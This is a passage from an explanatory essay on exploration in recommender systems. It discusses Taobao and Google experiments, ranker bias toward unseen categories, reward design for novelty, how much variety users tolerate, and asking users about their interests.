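| Random items from new categories | +0.12% (not significant) | −0.17% (not significant) |

A single day has too few near misses from new categories. Using two weeks of near misses produced a gain of 2.72%, and using 60 days was hardly better than using 30.

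Fan and colleagues conclude from the last row that exploration fails when it offers items the ranker can't evaluate well. But as they describe the system, every added item still has to get past the ranker, and most of the random items probably never reached the screen. If the feed had displayed many random items from new categories, the number of newly met categories would have risen almost automatically, but it barely moved. The trial may therefore reveal little about how people respond to random novelty.

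### A ranker that expected too much

Taobao's ranker overestimated clicks more for new categories than for those the feed had shown recently. It predicted 1.147 times as many clicks as users made for new categories, compared with 1.042 times for recently shown ones. The ratio for new categories rose to 1.241 when the company boosted the scores of their items, partly because a boost multiplies predictions that are already too high. Many recommenders count unchosen items as disliked, which might be expected to cause the opposite error of underrating what a person hasn't seen.

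The ranker learns almost entirely from items that the feed displayed, so an item that a user never saw isn't a negative example. When nothing in a user's history relates to gardening, the ranker relies on how people usually respond to gardening videos. But the feed mostly shows those videos to people it predicted would like them. A user who has spent months on the app without watching any is probably less interested in gardening videos than those people are.

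So a modern ranker doesn't have to treat unseen options as disliked, and it can make mistakes by ignoring the information in a missing choice. For a similar reason, models trained only on the films people chose to rate overestimate how much people would like the rest. How informative a missing choice is depends on how much the person was exposed to the option, and a category missing from the past 15 days may have been shown often before that.

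But the ratio doesn't show that the ranker overrates everything unfamiliar. Taobao can compare predictions with clicks only for items that the feed displayed, and the feed displays what the ranker scores highly. Suppose a user would click on 10% of the videos in each of ten new categories. The ranker predicts 15% for five of the categories and 5% for the other five, so it is right on average. The feed then displays only the first five, and the logs show 1.5 times as many predicted clicks as real ones. For the other five categories, the ranker predicts half the true rate, but Taobao can't detect the error because the feed never displays them.

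Taobao's method can't correct that second error, because it offers only what the ranker has scored highly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the ranker's blind spots. They all work for Alibaba, and company policy kept them from publishing absolute figures for how much people watched, which makes the results harder for outsiders to assess.

The bedtime reminders were a better test of low scores because the app boosted them into feeds where they would otherwise have ranked too low to appear. If Luo and colleagues are right about why the feeds changed afterwards, some of the low scores for celebrity videos were wrong.

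### New topics from a language model

A Google experiment seems at first to contradict the Taobao result. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on an unnamed video service with billions of users, evidently YouTube. A language model reads the titles of videos a person has watched, grouped by similarity, and describes the person's interests in words. For each interest, it suggests three related topics that would be new to the person. The service then looks for videos on one of the known interests and one of the new topics, and the usual ranker decides which to display.

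Videos on the new topics got 40.91% fewer displays than videos on the known interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they were displayed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranker does poorly at surfacing new topics. That would fit the higher watch rate, because a ranker that underrates new topics would let only the very best of those videos be displayed.

But an accurate, unbiased ranker could produce the same pattern. Suppose the ranker displays any video that the person has at least a 10% chance of watching. All 100 candidates on known interests have a 12% chance. Of 100 candidates on new topics, 59 have a 13.6% chance and 41 have a 5% chance. The new topics then get 41% fewer displays and a watch rate about 13% higher.

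The two companies also measured different things. Google compared how people responded to two sets of videos, while Taobao compared people's responses with the ranker's predictions. People could watch new topics more often than familiar ones and still watch them less often than the ranker predicted. Google's new topics were also closely related to things the person already watched, which made them much safer to recommend than a random category.

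The overall effects were tiny. Over more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. With so many users, even changes this small were statistically significant.

### Who pays for exploration

Exploration can serve two purposes, which differ in who benefits from it. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "user exploration" for helping a person discover new interests. The person who sees the bad recommendations then also benefits from the good ones. But a service may also show someone a video mainly to find out how good the video is. Suppose it tries a new pottery video on 100 people, 90 of whom are bored, and learns that pottery fans love it. Thousands of pottery fans benefit later, but the 90 bored viewers gain nothing, and neither do the people whose videos would otherwise have appeared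 in those viewers' feeds.

An ordinary experiment can easily miss the later benefit of exploration. If half the users see exploratory videos, only their recommendations get worse at first, but the service uses what it learns to improve everyone's. Su, Wang and colleagues note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024) that standard tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. In their experiment at Google, they gave each group of users a separate set of videos, so that neither could benefit from the other's exploration. Over three months, exploration increased the number of videos that users could discover by roughly 50%.

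To test whether this mattered to users, they ran another experiment with a smaller set of available videos. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Exploration therefore probably benefits users in the long run, although this conclusion depends on combining two experiments and assuming that adding videos helps users about as much as removing them hurts.

A designer can reduce the cost by rewarding novelty only when people enjoy it. One of Chen and colleagues' methods trains the recommender with the reward

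$$R = \begin{cases} c\,R_e & \text{if the item reveals a new interest} \\ R_e & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_e$ is the ordinary reward, based on how the person responds, and $c$ is greater than 1. Say an enjoyed video is worth 1 and an ignored one 0. With $c = 3$, an enjoyed video on a new topic is worth 3 and an ignored one is still worth 0. If the designer instead added a bonus of 2 for novelty, an ignored video on a new topic would be worth 2, twice as much as a familiar video that the person enjoyed. The system would then learn to pester people with novelty.

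All these studies measure benefits largely by what people watch, which may not be what is good for them. The bedtime reminders were meant to get people to go to sleep, but total time on the app rose by 2.18% during the week they ran and was still up by about 1% for most of the next six weeks. A video app would usually count this as successful exploration.

Showing people new categories also affects light and heavy users differently. Someone who opens an app once a week loses a larger share of their viewing to each new category they dislike, and may leave before the service has learned anything useful. On Taobao, the share of new categories in the feed rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users and not at all among the least active, who generate too few near misses for the system to reuse. In Google's trial, however, most of the extra satisfied watch time came from casual users.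 Wang and colleagues think this is partly because the language model can infer a casual user's few main interests from very little data, so the gain may have little to do with novelty.

### How much novelty is too much?

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (April 2026) tried to find the point where more novelty stops helping. They ran four recommenders on old records of film ratings and music listening, sorted the recommendation lists by how varied they were, and checked how often each list contained the next item the person chose. On the music data, one recommender did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. People with short histories seemed to reach their limit sooner.

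This is weak evidence about what people will tolerate, because nobody in the study saw the lists, and the test has the same missing-data problem as other offline tests.

The finding about short histories may also be partly an artefact. Ayiku and colleagues place a person's limit at the first level of variety where the success rate fails to rise. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% at the lowest level to 20% at the next. With one record at each level, the observed rate rises only if the first record is a failure and the second a success, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The method would therefore classify 82% of such people as having already reached their limit, although more variety was helping all of them. With 100 records at each level, this error rate would fall to about 3%.

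Experiments suggest that people tolerate a fair amount of novelty. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, cites an earlier study in which people had a significantly lower opinion of a list when more than 60% of it was exploratory. Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, let 22 people use a film recommender for 53 days and switch freely between a personalized list and one that reserved 60% of its places for a wider mix of genres. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalized recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones.

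Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalization and that variety works best as an option. The second conclusion seems sensible, but the click rates are poor evidence for the first. The study covered 1,867 recommendations. If these were split evenly between the two lists, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if every click were independent. Click rates also don't show which list people chose to use. Participants used the controls, changing their settings 248 times and telling the system at least 79 times not to recommend something again.

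*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) gives users a similar switch, but its test used a language model playing 300 people. Of the simulated users with long histories, 72.7% preferred the exploratory list, while those with short histories leaned towards the list without exploration. Both kinds of list performed poorly. At most 3% contained even one film from the hidden set that the person had rated highly, compared with at least 65% for ordinary collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people liked.

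### Asking instead of testing

A service could also ask people what they would like to see. Suppose someone who likes travel videos watches 30% of the ones in their feed, and someone who doesn't like them watches 10%. A service that starts with no idea whether a person likes travel videos would typically need to show them 20 to 25 to be 95% sure. For 30 unfamiliar categories, that means at least 600 videos. If people answer a direct question correctly 80% of the time, one answer provides about as much evidence as ten videos.

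Whether asking a question is less trouble than a trial depends on what is being tried. Swiping past ten short videos takes perhaps half a minute, and some people would find that less annoying than a questionnaire. A question is better for films, since watching ten takes twenty hours, and for restaurants and clothes, where a failed trial means a wasted meal or a coat to send back.

Google's researchers have shown that people can judge a description of their own interests. In a survey, they showed thousands of American users a few videos each from their own history, with the language model's label for those videos. More than 80% said the label described the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. The complaints included outdated interests and interests inferred from a few stray views, which a person could correct in seconds. But the survey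 covered only topics that people already watched, not the new topics, where a service has the most to learn.

People asked about unfamiliar things can only report what they expect, so a listener who thinks jazz is all long saxophone solos will say no to jazz. It may be more useful to ask whether they have ever tried it, because the answer shows whether they are refusing from experience or guessing. If they haven't, the service can offer a track and explain why.

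Kim tested this kind of openness with 94 paid online workers, who used two versions of a film recommender. One mixed exploratory films into the recommendations without saying so, as many services do, and the other put them in a separate, labelled list. People gave significantly more feedback on the exploratory films when they knew the films were exploratory, and they rated the labelled version higher for trust and satisfaction. However, they were being paid to choose a film and answer questions about it, and might have ignored the exploratory list at home.
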